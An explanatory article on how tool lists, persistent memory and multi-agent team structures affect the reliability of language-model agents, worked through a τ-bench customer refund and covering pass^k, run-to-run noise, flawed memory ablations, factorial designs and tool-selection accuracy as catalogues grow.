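# How tools, memory and team structure affect the reliability of language-model agents

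## What are tools, memory, team structure and reliability in an agent system?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Developers use agents to write software, search the web and deal with customers. To make an agent more capable, they give it tools, which are external functions such as a database query or a code runner. They also give it memory that outlasts one conversation, or have several agents work on the same task as a team. All of these additions change the text that a model reads before it acts.

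### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that serves customers under a written policy, while a second language model plays the customer. The test's online shop has 500 users and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04.

Before she writes anything, the program around the model assembles a prompt. It holds the shop's policy and a tool schema for each tool: the text that tells the model the tool's name, purpose and arguments. The return tool takes an order number, a list of item numbers and a payment method for the refund. A schema can carry rules as well. The one for exchanges tells the agent to explain the exchange and get a yes from the customer before going ahead. The loop then runs like this:

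1. Mei Davis writes that she wants to return the bottle. The program adds her message to the prompt and calls the model.
2. The policy requires the agent to identify her by email, or by name and zip code. Once it has these details, the model outputs a call to the look-up tool. The model produces only text; the program runs the function, then adds both the call and the tool result (her user ID) to the prompt.
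3. The program calls the model again, and this time the model asks for order #W2890441. The result lists items, prices and the order's status. The policy allows a return only if the status is "delivered".
4. The model writes to the customer, sets out the item and the refund, and waits for a yes. The money may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card she already has.
5. After the yes, the model outputs the return call. The program executes it, and the order's status changes to "return requested".
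6. The model reads the confirmation and tells the customer. With no further call to make, the loop ends.

If the status at step 3 had been "pending", the agent would have had to refuse the return. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), refusal is the right outcome in many tasks of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. The tools' code enforces some of the shop's rules. For example, it returns an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. But the rule about waiting for a yes exists only as text, so nothing stops an agent that ignores it.

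Coding agents run on the same cycle. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the program appends each tool call and each piece of the model's reasoning to the original prompt and sends the whole back, as InfoQ (2026) describes, until the model produces a closing message. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the loop into symbols. At step t the model, π, reads the history h and picks an action a; the environment, E, returns a result o; and the program adds the pair to the history:

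a(t) = π(h(t)), o(t) = E(a(t)), h(t+1) = h(t) + (a(t), o(t))

The task history h consists of the messages, actions and results that build up during one task. The program has to resend it with each call to the model. OpenAI notes that the prompt for every new turn includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns. The input is therefore much larger than the output, and in τ-bench it accounted for 95.9% of the cost of running the agent. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill it. The program must then cut the oldest material or replace part of the history with a shorter summary, which is called compaction.

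The transcript is the agent's only record of the state of the refund. If a wrong item number gets into it at step 3, it will still be there at step 5. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes the standard customer-service agent as recovering the state of the task from its transcript, and tests the alternative of showing the model a separate ledger of observed facts.

Persistent memory is stored outside the context window and remains after the task ends. Mei Davis's return does not need it, but suppose that last month she asked for refunds to go to her gift card and the agent saved a note. When she writes again, a retrieval step finds the note and the program adds it to the prompt, alongside the policy and her message. The note may spare her a question about where to send the refund, but it may also be out of date if she has since given the card away. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais,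 2026) describes how Reflexion, a design from 2023, applied persistent memory to repeated attempts at a task. An agent that fails writes a critique of its own attempt, stores it, and reads it before trying again.

### The same refund with a team

A team is two or more agents that work on one task and exchange results. Researchers call this a multi-agent system. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) divided customer-service jobs among three agents built from the same model. An orchestrator plans the work and is the only agent that talks to the customer. A database agent is the only one that calls tools. A policy adviser answers questions about the rules, starting from a fresh context each time, and quotes the lines it relies on.

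In that arrangement, Mei Davis's message goes to the orchestrator, which sends the database agent to find her and her order. The database agent can make up to four calls before it must report back. The orchestrator then queries the adviser on whether the order qualifies, and the adviser returns the rule about delivered orders. Once Mei Davis agrees, the orchestrator sends a write instruction, which the database agent cannot veto and turns into a single tool call.

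The single agent found the order number in a tool result and copied it into the return call. In the team, the number passed from the tool result into a report, then into a write order, and then into the call. Each handover could drop or alter information. Yang and Shi's orchestrator never saw the tool schemas, which only the database agent had, and the database agent did not execute about three quarters of its write orders exactly as written. The team also needs at least two model calls for a turn with a tool call, while the single agent needs one.

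Kim and colleagues sort teams by who may message whom. In the table, n is the number of agents, k the number of steps each may take, r the number of orchestrator rounds, d the number of debate rounds and p the number of rounds of direct messages between members. A single agent makes about k model calls.

| Structure | Who exchanges messages | How the team reaches a result | Model calls, roughly |
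|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody; each agent only hands its output to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | n × k |
| Centralized | The orchestrator with each of the others | The orchestrator assigns work and combines what comes back | r × n × k, plus r |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | The agents debate until they agree | d × n × k |
| Hybrid | As in a centralized team, with some direct messages between members | The orchestrator decides after members have also compared notes | r × n × k, plus r and p |

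Yang and Shi chose a centralized structure for the refund team because a conversation with one customer needs one speaker. In an independent team, each agent would hold its own conversation with Mei Davis. If each could also write to the database, they might file several returns for an order that the policy lets her return only once. Kim and colleagues consider the independent structure suitable for ensemble-style reasoning, in which several agents work on a problem separately and the system pools their outputs.

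### Reliability and average success

The usual score for an agent is its average success rate. τ-bench counts an attempt as a success if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues concede that this test can be too generous, because an agent that files a return without waiting for the customer to confirm has broken the policy but may still pass.

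A success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose a shop tests two agents that each succeed on 90% of requests. One fails on the same tenth of requests every time, say those involving gift cards, and handles the rest perfectly. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request. The shop can send gift-card requests to its staff, but it can't tell in advance which requests the second agent will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into consistency (the same outcome on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions shift), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety (limits on how bad a failure can be). The paper argues that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable when the agent assists a person,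 but not when it works unattended.

They measure consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averaging over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. They found low consistency across all 15 models they tested, which were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, even though they turned off random sampling wherever the provider allowed it. Small numerical differences between server runs can still change what an agent does.

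A buyer usually wants an agent that is both consistent and right. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k attempts. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 75% and pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass@2 for the same record is 96%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run unit tests and keep the version that works, but not Mei Davis, who gets only one attempt.

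An agent that usually succeeds at a task may still be unlikely to succeed eight times in a row. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Real results seldom follow this rule, because tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench tests, succeeded on about 61% of retail attempts. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 2%, but its measured pass^8 was just under 25%, because it solved some tasks nearly every time. An average of 90% is compatible with any pass^8 from 43%, when all tasks are equally hard, to 90%, when the agent always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Pass^k therefore has to be measured rather than calculated from the average. To separate consistency from skill, *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by pass^1, which gives 1 for an agent that solves the same tasks every time and about 0.4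 for GPT-4o over eight attempts.

### Many steps, and the chance to recover

The same multiplication applies inside a single task. If a job has 100 necessary steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). This shows how small error rates can add up over a long task, but it isn't a forecast, because it assumes that steps fail independently, that each one matters equally and that no error is repaired.

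None of this holds for the refund. A misread order number causes errors in every later step that uses it, so errors are concentrated in a few runs and more of the others are error-free. Error rates may also rise as the task goes on, which makes success less likely than the simple calculation predicts. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and concluded that failure compounds non-linearly with task length. Some steps also matter much more than others. Yang and Shi cite an analysis of τ-bench runs by Cuadron and colleagues in which each deviation in an action that changes the database cut the odds of success by more than 90%, while errors in looking something up had little effect.

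Recovering from errors changes the chance of finishing most. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected faults such as timeouts into the tools of a simple agent, which recovered from 38 of the 47 it met, or 81%. At that rate, the chance of an unrepaired error in the 100-step job would fall from 1% per step to about 0.2%, and the chance of finishing would rise from 37% to about 83%. This estimate is generous because a timeout produces an error message, whereas a wrong item number looks like any other. The study was also small and used older models. In the refund, an error may be impossible to repair after step 5, because the shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order.

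### Stressors, and what to expect of them

A stressor is a feature of the system or its load that an experimenter varies, while holding the task fixed, to see whether reliability falls. For example, Mei Davis, her order and the correct final database stay the same, but the agent has 150 tools to choose from instead of 15, a long unrelated conversation before hers in its history, or two other agents to work with. *ReliabilityBench* uses reworded requests and failing tools as stressors. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) adds transient errors and partial outputs to tool results without changing the task's constraints.

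There are good reasons to expect tools, memory and teammates to help. Without the database, the agent could only guess at the order's status. A well-written tool also rejects some mistakes. A saved note keeps a fact that would otherwise drop out of the context window. Teammates can explore several routes at once, read long material in separate contexts and check one another's work.

There are equally good reasons to expect tools, memory and teams to make agents less reliable. Each tool adds a schema to read and another way to choose wrongly. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail conversations, they traced 55% of the failures to wrong arguments in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. Memory adds text that may be outdated or irrelevant. Members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses information. Kim and colleagues call this loss a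 "coordination tax", and it can be large. In *TeamGym* (2026), a test of group decisions in which each agent holds part of the information, success rose from 55.3% to 78.6% when the limit on each message went from 32 to 128 tokens (word fragments). According to *When to Use Subagents* (2026), dividing a job also hurts performance when its steps depend closely on one another, because it breaks the links between them.

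A team's handovers can introduce as many errors as its checks catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checks catch half of all errors in the 100-step job, which raises the chance of finishing from 37% to 61%. If the checking requires 50 handovers, each of which also goes right 99% of the time and is itself unchecked, the chance drops back to 37%. *The More the Better?* (2026) found something close to this in a financial review task. Teams caught more of the hidden defects on the three models that had room to improve, but they raised more false alarms on every model and used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens as a single agent. When missed defects and false alarms were weighted equally, the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

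## How can a study tell a stressor's effect from noise?

An agent's score varies from run to run even when the agent hasn't changed. A study that gives the refund agent 150 tools, or a store of old notes, therefore has to show that the score changed by more than it would between repeated runs. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a comparison of two coding-agent configurations on five tasks. One led by 0.054, entirely because it was 0.300 ahead on a single task. Jarmak then ran each configuration three more times. The lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and both configurations scored 0.800 every time on the decisive task, so one unlucky run had produced the original difference.

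### How far scores move on their own

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The success rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with random sampling turned off. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points, which could come from this variation alone. Jarmak notes that runs diverge early, and each difference changes the text the model reads next.

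Scores on some benchmarks vary less between runs. In three complete reruns of *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that call tools on visual tasks, scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Each rerun used a fresh simulated user, which also adds variation. Scores were much noisier in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), which had coding agents operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

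Wiedmann and colleagues' 54% describes individual attempts, while the other two studies report averages over many tasks, where good and bad luck partly cancel. The noise in an average also depends on how consistently the agent solves each task. For an agent that averages 50% over 100 tasks, the score's standard deviation is 5 points if the agent has an independent 50% chance of solving each task, and zero if it always solves the same 50. A noise estimate from one model and benchmark therefore can't be used for another.

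### Changing one factor, and only one

The simplest sound comparison changes one factor and keeps the model, tasks and scoring the same. This is hard because a new component usually adds text and computation too. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave agents a prewritten plan for each of a set of retail tasks from τ²-bench. Because a plan also makes the prompt longer, they gave a second group the same number of words, taken from the shop's policy and shuffled, in the same wrapper. Over 265 matched pairs of runs, the real plan raised success by 7.17 points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The comparison controls for length but not for readability, since the shuffled words lack the plan's coherence as well as its advice.

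Studies also need to control for computation. When Zhang and colleagues added planning, memory, checking and repair all at once, DeepSeek V4 Flash used about 251,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for the plain agent. It succeeded slightly less often, but if it had succeeded more often, it would have been unclear whether the components or the extra tokens were responsible. Giving both agents the same token budget removes that ambiguity. For a team, that budget has to cover the tokens used by all members combined.

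Researchers must also check that the agent used the component. Wiedmann and colleagues found that asking an agent to verify its answer barely changed how it verified, while giving it a dedicated verification tool changed this a lot. Someone who compared only the scores with and without the instruction might conclude that verification is useless, even though the agents had hardly done more of it.

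### Four faults in a study of memory

In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) show that a comparison can go wrong in all these ways at once. Their system divides a question among several agents, which find evidence, reason about it, criticise the reasoning and write the answer. A persistent store keeps the reasoning from each question and retrieves it for similar ones. To test whether the store helped, they ran an ablation, a comparison with one component switched off. They found four faults in their earlier measurements and drew from each a condition for a sound comparison.

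**The component must run.** The system wrote reasoning to the memory store but never read it, so both arms of every earlier ablation had run without memory. Other parts had also failed unnoticed. For example, a program meant to re-rank search results kept the existing order whenever its requests failed, so the system appeared to work. Son and colleagues recommend giving each component a counter and requiring the run's summary to show that it is above zero. For the corrected study, they also sent live test queries and required them to trigger recall with memory on but not with it off. Testing only with memory off would prove little, because an unconfigured store also returns nothing.

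**Runs must be independent.** A working memory store can retrieve answers from an earlier run of the same test. In one run, all 100 questions already had stored reasoning. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, the score rose with every rerun in all six groups of otherwise identical runs. Three groups had two runs each and the other three had three, so the probability of this happening by chance is (1/2)³ × (1/6)³, or about 0.0006. Clearing the store between runs lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228.

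**The arms of a comparison must differ only in the factor being tested.** In one case, the switch that turned memory off also moved the system to a different process and changed its source of evidence. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, memory added 1 point when both arms used the same repaired step to extract the chosen letter. The gain had appeared to be 37 points when only one arm had the repair.

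Time can also confound a comparison. In Son and colleagues' experiment, the arm with memory ran first in all eight pairs of runs, and the servers slowed by a factor of about 3.5 during the campaign. The arm without memory gave up on 20 questions, while the arm with memory gave up on one. Son and colleagues can't tell whether memory, the order or the time of day caused the difference. They recommend alternating which arm goes first and checking that the two arms' requests differ in exactly one field. They did not repeat the experiment in alternating order, so their final results still have this problem.

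**The effect must exceed the noise.** In one study, repeated runs of the same configuration had a standard deviation of 0.046 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, which gives bands of ±0.09 and ±0.10. The researchers had planned to report differences between their system and the baselines, but all of these differences were smaller than the bands.

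The bands describe one score. The difference between two single runs is noisier by a factor of √2, so its band is about ±0.13 to ±0.14. Averaging n runs in each arm narrows it:

band = ±1.96 × SD × √(2/n)

If the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, a study needs eight runs per arm to narrow the uncertainty band to ±0.05. A study with one run per arm could not distinguish a 5-point gain from noise.

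But much of this noise came from the second fault. When each rerun can read the previous run's answers, scores drift upwards and the spread between runs grows. Once Son and colleagues cleared the store between runs, the standard deviation fell to 0.003 and 0.007, which gives bands of about ±0.006 to ±0.014. The wider bands came from contaminated runs, so they are an upper limit. Even when reruns agree closely, scores still depend on which questions happen to be in the test. One comparison stood at 0.704 to 0.614 after 50 questions but reversed to 0.622 to 0.646 after 100.

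### What the memory cost and bought

Dividing the work among agents reduced peak memory use, as Son and colleagues had hoped. They measured the KV cache, the memory where a server stores what the model has computed about the text in a call. It peaked at 14.3 MiB per question, compared with 35.5 MiB for a single call without retrieved evidence and 35.3 MiB for a single call with it. But the total across all calls was about 1.6 times higher, so the lower peak matters where peak memory is the bottleneck.

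Recall from the persistent store added 0.368 MiB to peak memory use, or about 2%, across eight datasets with about 100 questions per arm in each. The increase occurred because retrieved reasoning lengthens the prompt. Accuracy rose by 0.015, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.046. The interval is narrow because the comparison paired the two arms question by question, which cancels out differences in difficulty.

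Even the 0.015 gain is doubtful. Questions that the system failed to answer were counted as wrong, and the arm without memory had more of them. Leaving them out reduces the gain to 0.003. A ninth, combined dataset was excluded because it overlapped with three others. On that dataset, an outage during the second arm, the one without memory, caused 17 failures, against one in the other arm. Including it would have moved the interval to between 0.001 and 0.065, making the benefit of memory look statistically significant because of a server fault.

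The result is weak evidence about memory in general. Each benchmark question came with its own evidence and had no intended connection to the others. Once the store was empty, an agent could recall only its reasoning about unrelated questions from the same run. On six of the datasets, retrieval could return something for only 24% of questions. On those questions, the effect was −0.012, with an interval from −0.073 to 0.046. The benchmark therefore did not test memories like the note about Mei Davis's gift card, which helps because the same customer comes back. Son and colleagues argue that a benefit reported on unconnected questions is more likely to be an artifact than a finding.

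### Testing stressors together

A one-factor test can show that a large set of tools lowers success, and another can show that a long history does. Neither shows what happens to an agent that has both. A factorial experiment runs every combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund agent succeeds on 80% of requests, and that either stressor alone lowers this to 70%. If the losses simply add up, the agent with both will succeed on 60%. If it succeeds on only 45%, the stressors compound. The interaction is the departure from simple addition:

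interaction = both − tools only − history only + neither = 45 − 70 − 70 + 80 = −15 points

The two one-factor tests never measure the first term. A study also has to define "no interaction". If each stressor multiplies the success rate by a fixed factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount, the expected figure is 61%.

Measuring interactions takes many runs. Each factor with two settings doubles the number of combinations, so five factors need 32. An interaction between two factors also combines the noise of four scores, whereas a simple difference combines the noise of two, so measuring the interaction to the same precision takes twice as many runs per combination. With a standard deviation of 5 points, each of the four combinations needs 16 runs to reach a band of ±5 points.

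Wiedmann and colleagues tested a full grid of 432 configurations, varying the information given to the agent, its reasoning, its instructions to verify, its time limit and its model. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. A test that varied only the time limit, on a poorly informed agent with a small model, would have suggested that time hardly matters. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, which switches three tools on and off for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It reuses a one-shot baseline as the no-tools condition, so the difference between no tools and one tool also includes the effect of adding the agent loop.

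*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, working memory, structured reasoning and self-review. On questions that require several facts, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components over ten repeats. In single runs, adding self-review to tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.369 to 0.441. The same component can therefore help one model and hurt another. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable model in the study, the combinations scored almost the same.

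Liu concludes that the components' effects are mostly additive, because a formula without interactions predicted left-out combinations better than one with an extra term for each pair. But interactions could easily be present and too small to detect, because Liu fitted the 16 parameters of the formula with pairs to only 32 noisy scores, each from a single run. Tools alone, for example, scored 0.284 in its single run but averaged 0.233 over ten runs.

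### A test too easy to measure anything

A full grid and many repeats don't help if the score can't distinguish one agent from another. Zhang and colleagues built a test of tool coordination, which covers choosing tools, filling in arguments, ordering calls and recovering from errors. Six models attempted nine items three times each, and most scores were close to the maximum of 1.

They calculated the test's split-half reliability, which measures whether models that do well on one half of the items also do well on the other half. A good test scores close to 1, and they required at least 0.70. Theirs scored −2.116, so it gave no usable ranking of the models. A plain correlation can't fall below −1, but the standard correction for halving a test, 2r/(1 + r), would turn a correlation of −0.51 into about that figure.

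Adding six harder items raised the test's reliability to 0.349, still far too low. Seven of the ten models that returned valid answers to the new items scored a perfect 1, including Qwen Turbo, which succeeded on only 14% of the retail tasks without added components. Zhang and colleagues therefore could not examine whether an extra layer for coordinating tools helps most where a model coordinates them badly, and a "no difference" result from this test would have been uninformative.

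### From single agents to a team

Running every possible team many times is costly, so it would help to predict a team's reliability from tests of its members. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, adapt a method from safety engineering:

1. They sort requests into types and count each agent's failures on each type. Bayesian estimates under many different starting assumptions turn the counts into an interval for the agent's chance of failure.
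2. They write down which combinations of failures would make the whole system fail, in a Bayesian network: a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on the events that feed into it. The rule that combines the agents' answers can fail too.
3. They weight the types by how often each is expected in use. This mix can also be an interval.

Their example is an agent that reads a chemical's page at the European Chemicals Agency and lists its hazard statements. They replaced it with three agents, built on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and a majority vote. If V is the chance that the voting step fails and F the chance that at least two agents fail, then

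system failure = V + (1 − V) × F

No number of extra agents can bring this below V.

On pages with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The upper ends of the intervals for their failure rates are 2.6%, 12.9% and 43.7%. If the agents fail independently at these upper rates, at least two fail together 6.8% of the time, mostly because Gemini and Qwen both fail and outvote GPT-5-mini. A voting step that fails once in a thousand requests raises the total to 6.9%. For pages with one statement, the upper end is 3.4%. Assuming 20% of pages have one statement and 80% have several, the overall failure rate at these upper ends is 0.2 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 6.9, or 6.2%.

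| System | Chance of failure per request | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9–37.7% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Majority vote, predicted from the three agents | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Majority vote, estimated from its own results | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

Voting limits the effect of the worst agent but is not clearly more reliable than the best agent alone. If the voting step fails on 5% of requests, the predicted failure rate rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and most of the advantage over Gemini alone disappears.

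The vote failed in one of the 90 actual runs, which was better than predicted. The two weaker agents never failed on the same run, although about three such cases would be expected if their failures were independent. The one failure happened when a server error removed Gemini's answer, so the remaining two agents had to agree, and one had omitted a hazard statement. The network did not model this fallback.

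The mix of requests is often uncertain too. When Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of single-statement pages vary from 5% to 35%, the width of the vote's failure interval grew from 2.6 to 3.8 points. The same calculation puts that interval at about 2.9% to 6.7% and raises the upper end of GPT-5-mini's interval from 3.6% to 4.4%. The two intervals had barely touched but now clearly overlap, which weakens the case for either choice. More tests of the agents would still narrow the vote's interval more than better knowledge of the mix would.

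Those tests would need new chemicals rather than more repeats, because repeated runs on the same page are not independent evidence. The study covered nine substances, with ten runs per agent on each, and all of Gemini's failures came from one substance. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the interval became 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote. These intervals are too wide to show which is more reliable.

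## Does giving an agent more tools make it less reliable?

The refund agent has 15 tools, while some commercial assistants have hundreds. More tools let an agent do more, and the gain can be large. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, and gave them 158 tools for seven common applications. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, takes at least four steps with mouse and keyboard but only one tool call. With up to 15 steps per task, OpenAI's o3 completed 8.3% of tasks without the tools and 20.4% with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 7.4% to 20.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet was already much better at operating the desktop and gained less, from 40.1% to 43.3% with up to 50 steps.

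A retrieval step gave these agents only the tools for the application in use, rather than all 158. When Jia and colleagues removed that step for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. It still completed twice as many tasks as it had without tools. The whole loss came from tasks that a tool could speed up, where success fell from 24.9% to 18.0%. Some of the difference may be noise, since shuffling the tool descriptions changed the overall score by 2.2 points.

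Claude 4 Sonnet also succeeded less often on tasks for which more of the tools were useful. Those tasks are harder anyway, and success on them fell without tools too, so the drop doesn't show that extra tools did harm. On tasks that call for four rounds of tool use, it completed 16.7% with tools and none with mouse and keyboard alone.

### What goes wrong with a long tool list

Every tool's schema takes up space in the prompt, even if the agent never calls the tool. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much space schemas use at Alibaba Cloud, which lets agents manage its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The schemas of 120 tools for running virtual networks took up more than 166,000 tokens (about 1,400 per tool) with two Qwen models, and more than 56,000 (about 470 per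 tool) with models that split the same text into fewer tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 200,000-token context window, had room for at most 125 of the company's tools.

Each request to the model includes the tool list again. One networking task, with 60 tools and about ten rounds of tool selection, used some 929,000 tokens on Claude Opus 4.5 and cost an estimated $1, even though the provider could reuse its processing of the repeated text. Long lists also slow the model down. Qwen3-MAX took over 100 seconds to produce a tool call when given 120 tools and over 200 seconds when given 180.

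A longer list is also more likely to contain similar tools. The refund agent has to distinguish a return from an exchange. An office assistant connected to both Gmail and Outlook has two tools for sending email, and a request to email the team fits both. An agent can choose the wrong tool because the two are similar, even if they are the only tools on its list.

The model may also choose the right tool but fill in its arguments wrongly, or call no tool at all. As the tool lists grew in the Alibaba tests, the share of requests with no tool call rose from 8.0% to 19.0%, and malformed calls became more common. OSWorld-MCP shows a similar drop in tool use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the full tool list, the share of suitable tasks it completed with the help of a tool fell from 20.4% to 12.4%.

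Many experiments on tool count check only which tool the model chose, so they would miss a call to the right tool with a wrong argument. Such mistakes are common even when the list of tools is short, as the failed retail conversations in τ-bench showed.

### How much accuracy falls

LongFuncEval (Kate and colleagues, 2025), an early test of long tool lists, used 49 to 741 tools. Performance fell by 7% to 85%, according to *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026). That range is too wide to give a general rate of decline. In a milder case from the Alibaba tests, with every tool in the prompt, Qwen3.6-plus chose the right one for 92.4% of requests with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640.

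Gillespie and Perry tested how well three models could pick the tools that fit a request, in a single step, from catalogues of 51 to 584 tools. The largest catalogue came from a working office assistant and covered 110 services such as Gmail and Jira, and they sampled the smaller ones from it. When the request named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", scores stayed above 90% at every size. Requests that described only the need, such as emailing the team about Monday's deadline, were much harder, and scores on them fell by 16 to 23 points as the catalogue grew.

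The scores combine precision, the share of the chosen tools that are valid for the request, and recall, the share of the valid tools that the model chose. F1 is an average of the two that is high only if both are high. For GPT-5.4, precision fell from 68% to 60%, recall from 55% to 37%, and F1 from 58.2% to 42.1%. F1 also dropped by 14.9 points on 731 requests that appeared at every size, so the fall wasn't due to a changing mix of requests.

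The drop in recall exaggerates the harm, however, because the average number of valid tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 as the catalogue grew. If a model always picked one valid tool and nothing else, its recall would fall from about 63% to 31% without the model making a mistake. A user who wants one email sent needs only one of those valid tools. With all 584 tools in view, GPT-5.4 still picked at least one correct tool for 69% of requests.

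The fall in precision is better evidence of confusion, because extra valid tools don't lower precision and, if anything, make an agent more likely to pick a valid tool by chance. The most common error with the full catalogue was giving a specific request to a general-purpose assistant, which accounted for 19% of GPT-5.4's choices.

### Too many skills, or skills too alike?

A skill is a description of something an agent can do and instructions for doing it. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025. A skill may call an external tool or contain only instructions, but the agent chooses it by its description, so a large library of skills poses the same problem as a long list of tools.

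One reason to build such libraries is that a single agent with skills can sometimes replace a team, according to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026). Each member's role becomes one or more skills, and the skills' instructions include the handovers. For example, a team in which separate agents break up a maths problem, solve it and verify the answer becomes a single model call that does the three steps in turn.

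With GPT-4o-mini in both versions, accuracy went from 94% to 92% on school maths problems and from 84% to 88% on questions that require several facts. Token use fell by 54% on average and response time by about half. Both versions scored 100% on a coding test, but Li checked only that the code was syntactically valid. The method suits teams whose members use the same model, see the same history and can take turns. It can't reproduce a debate, independent attempts at the same problem or members with private information. Each converted agent had only three or four skills and used all of them, so these results don't show how well an agent chooses skills from a library.

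To test that, Li built artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills and wrote requests that each had one correct skill. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li describes this as a "phase transition", in which accuracy holds steady up to a critical size and then drops sharply, and fits a formula to the results:

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

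N is the number of skills, α is the highest accuracy, κ is the number of skills at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply accuracy declines. For GPT-4o-mini, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72. For GPT-4o, κ is 83.5 and γ is 1.56.

This formula describes a smooth curve with no critical point. With the values for GPT-4o-mini and a maximum of 97%, each added skill lowers accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points at 20 skills, 0.65 points near 42 skills, where the curve is steepest, and 0.2 points at 150. The measurements do stay flat for longer than the curve, with accuracy of about 95% at 20 skills where the curve gives 90%. But Li also writes that accuracy "degrades steadily" beyond 30 skills, which fairly describes a plateau followed by a steep slope. κ is not a safe limit either, because accuracy has already halved by that point.

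The way Li built the libraries could produce much of this slope by itself. The pool held 200 skill templates, five for each of 40 categories, and each library was a random sample from it. A small library seldom contains two skills from the same category, while the full set has five competing for every request. Suppose a model always finds the right category but then guesses among the skills in it. Its expected accuracy is the number of categories in the library divided by the number of skills:

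| Skills in the library | Li's fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini | Right category, then a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The guessing model has no limit on how many skills it can handle, yet its accuracy declines much as GPT-4o-mini's does. A growing number of lookalike skills could therefore explain the decline, as Li also suggests. The similarity doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini was guessing, because the templates in a category differed in how specific they were.

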